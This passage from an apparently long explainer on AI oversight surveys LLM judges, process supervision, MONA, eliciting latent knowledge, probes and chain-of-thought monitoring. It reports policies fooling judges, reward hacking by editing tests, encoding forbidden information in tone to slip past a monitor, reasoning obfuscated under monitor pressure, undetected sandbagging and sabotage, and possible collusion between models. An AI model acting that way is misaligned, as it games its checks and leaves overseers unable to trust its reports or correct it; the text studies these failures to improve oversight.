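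Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × M

The difference therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason before it answered, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference was only 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so a small difference may mean only that the model makes few mistakes.

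Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou trained a policy with such a panel as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three models, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

When told to recompute the answer before deciding, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Taking the reward from a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answer also prevented the exploitation.

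This remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problems. Zhou's judge, which was allowed to reason, solved 93%, while the policy it graded was right only 20% of the time. The DeepMind judge could solve 66%. If it had to answer first, it would reject many correct solutions to problems beyond its ability, and the policy can't learn to surpass the judge without rewards on those problems. In Zhou's programming experiment, answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse. The method also works only for short answers that a program can compare, so a developer would need something else, such as a critic, for long reports or problems that the judge can't solve.

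### What a developer can monitor

A developer who has no answers for her main task can usually find or make some for similar tasks. She can keep those tasks out of training and use them to check at intervals how often the judge accepts wrong answers. If that rate rises from 65% to 90%, as it did in Zhou's main experiment, about 40 wrong answers from each version of the policy would usually be enough to detect the rise. Before training starts, she can also multiply the rate by the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, to see which settings are most at risk. In Zhou's experiments, the higher this product was in a setting, the more severely the policy went on to exploit the judge.

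She can also look for warning signs that need no answers:

- The solver's text addresses the judge or imitates its verdict.
- The judge's evaluations get shorter and repeat the solver's reasoning.
- The critic stops conceding, or wins almost every debate.

She can match solvers and critics from different stages of training to see whether the two sides are still learning. A steady win rate between the current versions could mean that both are improving equally or that neither is. When Kenton and colleagues matched each version with opponents from slightly earlier and later, both sides seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, roughly when accuracy levelled off. But the judge decides who wins these matches, so a solver that has found a new way to fool the judge would also appear to improve.

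Testing a system on new problems may not reveal that it is exploiting the judge if the same judge grades them, because the tricks carry over. In the DeepMind experiments, the difference between training and held-out rewards was smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they were based on correct answers, probably because tricks that fool the judge generalize more widely than mathematical skill.

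A stronger judge can be fooled too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using one in place of an answer key on tasks that have none. But in Zhou's experiment, answers that the policy had learned to write for a small judge also misled a model more than three times that judge's size. The larger model accepted 57% of wrong answers before the policy's training and 77% after. Without an answer key, that rise would have looked like progress. A developer should investigate if a stronger judge's approval falls, but she can conclude little from a rise.

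One training run in which the policy doesn't exploit the judge is also weak evidence that it won't in the next. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a different model, the policy exploited the judge in three of the runs. Its answers became longer in those three, whereas the accepted wrong answers in the main experiment had become shorter, so no single rule about length would have detected the problem in both experiments.

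Some failures would not show up in any of these checks. The DeepMind accuracy figures count a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success. The solver and the critic are also the same model, so both may miss the same error. And the method works only while each side tries to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge, and a critic that deliberately let an error pass would look the same as one that had found nothing wrong.

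## Reading the system's reasoning and what it knows

An overseer who sees only a finished answer cannot tell whether sound reasoning or a lucky mistake produced it. She can learn more by grading the system's individual steps, reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, or examining the model's internal state while it works.

### Grading steps instead of answers

*Outcome-based supervision* rewards a model for its final result, while *process-based supervision* rewards it for each step along the way. If an agent calculates how much storage the database needs, outcome-based supervision checks the total and process-based supervision checks each line of the calculation.

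Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome supervision with process supervision on school mathematics. For outcome supervision, they trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people. Each model then produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People also checked the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer.

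| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained model more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but its solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 8% if both raters had to find a fault and 32% if one was enough.

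Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that process supervision also led to more right answers. They trained reward models to choose among solutions and did not retrain the model that wrote them. Their process reward model learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step can give a long solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 98% and one at 20% give a score of 17%. On 500 problems from MATH, a harder set, this model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

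Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of supervision. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, about an eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. In smaller experiments that trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions, process supervision did better at every dataset size, but a little of it did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The labels in those experiments came from the large process reward model instead of people. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because the process reward model came out slightly ahead in the last two rows of the table, which make the same kind of comparison.

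Outcome supervision may look better in mathematics than it would elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with human labels on individual steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to check steps, which helps in mathematics because a bad step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, a bad step such as manipulating a user may raise the user's rating.

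Step labels are expensive, so developers usually train a model to grade steps, but a policy can exploit that model too. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on such grades can raise them without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard training sets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared format. This works only for steps that a program can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge only on whether its verdicts on final answers are right, and argues that this also makes it better at checking steps. The argument assumes that whether the steps are valid determines the outcome,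 so it would not cover the case of the manipulated user.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent can use an early step to make a later one easier, even when every step is graded. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, with an agent that wrote tests for a programming request and then code to pass them. A language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole request.

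Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the code then earns 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.85 and the code earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, 1.5 against 1.85, and so trains the agent to write trivial tests. MONA, which stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, trains each step only on its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

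The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. In the example, the first step now earns 0.9 or 0.85, so training favours the thorough tests. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that looked promising to the overseer in advance.

In the experiment, both methods used the same rewards. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on hidden tests.

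In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions got much worse, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

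The protection disappears if approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed model responded to the tone. This is a reason to be cautious about hindsight feedback, in which evaluators rate advice after seeing its simulated consequences. Such feedback can reward a plan that works for reasons the evaluator does not understand.

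MONA misses good plans whose value the overseer cannot see beforehand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and MONA would probably never have taught it. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that returns the expected output for each test, so developers have to choose steps short enough to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix reward hacking. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so it is unclear how much worse an agent that works for hours would perform with MONA.

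### A vault watched by a camera

MONA and process supervision limit the overseer to what she can judge herself. She might instead want the system to tell her what she cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with the example of a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through a camera. The system chooses its actions using a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner would see nothing wrong. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor may have to represent the theft and the photograph in its internal state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) means getting a model to report such information truthfully.

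The obvious approach is to train a second model, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The owner trains it on cases where she is sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases: a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's state represents about the diamond, and a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

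| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a photograph | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, training does not favour the translator. If the owner has unknowingly labelled some cases like the third, training favours the simulator, because its answer matches her label of "yes". As in the theory of partial observation, the labels record what the judge believes.

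Christiano and colleagues examined remedies by looking for a plausible case in which each would fail. One remedy is to give the people who label the data AI assistants, so that they can label harder cases correctly. But the reporter could then simulate a person with assistants, and would be wrong about any theft that fooled both the person and the assistants. Another is to favour simple or fast reporters, in the hope that translating is easier than simulating a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating is harder. Trainers could also penalise contradictory answers, but a simulated person's mistaken beliefs may be consistent with each other.

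These counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, but not that they would fail with an actual model. The researchers wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and ordinary models may be easier to read. There may also be no clear belief to report if nothing in a model's internal state corresponds to the question.

### Probing the internal state

The usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. A *probe* avoids relying on the answer. It is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. A linear probe gives each activation a weight:

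P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and the overseer fits the weights w and the constant b to statements she knows to be true or false.

Researchers fine-tuned language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested probes on them. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The probes did less well on questions harder than the ones used to fit them, which are the questions an overseer most needs help with. The models also had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so they had to keep representing the truth. A model that had learned to mislead in some other way might not represent it.

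In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth in a model's activations without using labels. They searched for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as truth should. Later work showed that many other features also meet this condition, so consistency failed to single out the truth, as in the vault example. In one experiment the method picked up the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

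The owner of the database could fit a probe to code with obvious security faults and test it on planted faults that reviewers usually miss. If the probe finds the obvious faults but misses the others, it may be tracking what a reviewer would notice. In that case the probe, like the reporter, would add little to what the reviewer could have told her.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. This is much easier to read than activations, although it may leave out part of what led to the action. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that an incomplete account is enough if an overseer can use it to predict particular things, such as whether the model will cause harm. *Monitorability* is the degree to which she can make these predictions.

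In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model while it trained on programming tasks. The stronger model had found two ways to avoid running the tests, both of which the researchers could later identify with a simple text search. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning, because the model often wrote openly that it would get around the tests. About 77% of the alarms GPT-4o raised when it saw the reasoning matched one of the two known exploits. Some of the rest may have been other kinds of cheating, so the monitor's true precision may be higher.

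The researchers then trained a less advanced model in an environment where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. They rewarded one version for passing the tests, and a second version only if it passed the tests and its reasoning also got past the monitor. The second version solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated often, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The model wrote harmless-looking plans and then edited the tests anyway. An overseer who relied on the monitor would wrongly conclude that the cheating had almost stopped, as an auditor might when agents hide their violations.

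Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter after training, allowing up to 32 attempts at a task until one passed. Early in training, the penalised model did better even with the filter. After about a quarter of the training, the penalised model's cheating solutions began to pass the filter much more often, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low. The filter's drawback was that the unpenalised model often used all 32 attempts without producing an acceptable solution. The researchers could tell when the penalty had stopped helping only because they had a separate measure of cheating, which a developer may not have.

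The monitor in the training experiment saw only the reasoning, and the cheating was simple enough that the model could do it without planning it in writing. More complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without revealing it in the reasoning. Even so, the result qualifies the claim by Lightman and colleagues that process supervision makes reasoning easier to interpret. Grading the steps of a solution can make it clearer, but grading the reasoning for signs of bad intent can teach a model to leave those signs out.

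### When the reasoning reveals less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, because that ability may be fragile. OpenAI tries to hide its models' reasoning from the automated graders that set their rewards. It later found that some graders had seen the reasoning, including one that graded 1.5% of the training runs used for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three models.

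OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grades, and the models' scores on monitorability tests stayed about the same. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern about the mistake. But both tests could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those, this would involve 15 training runs in a million. That is too few to change average grades, but over a very long training the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

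Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody grades it. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can change how it reasons, and that a model trained on an earlier model's text may inherit that model's habits. Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was somewhat reassured by how bad its models were at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*).

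OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in the reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which testers asked for it, but the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests.

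This complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of that difference could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Future models may put less of their reasoning into text that people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes each word. The safety researchers it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

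### What to train on and what to keep for checking

The overseer has to decide whether to train on each signal or keep it as a check. Training on a monitor's verdicts may improve behaviour at first, but it makes later verdicts less reliable. The same applies to probes and to planted opportunities to cheat. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that even training on examples that resemble the planted ones may make them less reliable as a check.

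She can use one part of the model's writing for monitoring and another for training. Baker and colleagues suggest applying process supervision to only part of the reasoning. For example, the database agent could reason in a section hidden from graders, then write an explanation of its design for them to grade step by step. Training on the explanation could still affect the hidden reasoning, because the same model writes both, so she would have to keep testing the monitor.

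Keeping the monitor out of the reward does not remove all pressure. While training OpenAI's stronger model, the researchers used the monitor's alarms to find and repair faulty tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that this repairs only the faults the monitor detects, which could slowly favour cheating that it misses, although they had found no evidence of this. The overseer can limit the risk by also auditing a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. Developers can also scan their training systems automatically for graders with access to the reasoning, which is how OpenAI discovered its mistake.

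She should measure the monitor again for every new version of the model. OpenAI released data and code for its monitorability tests in April 2026, so other developers can run many of them. She can also take 50 runs in which a protected log shows that the agent cheated and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught 47 with the last version and catches 30 with the new one, a one-third drop in alarms during ordinary use would not be evidence of better behaviour, because the monitor's lower catch rate could explain it.
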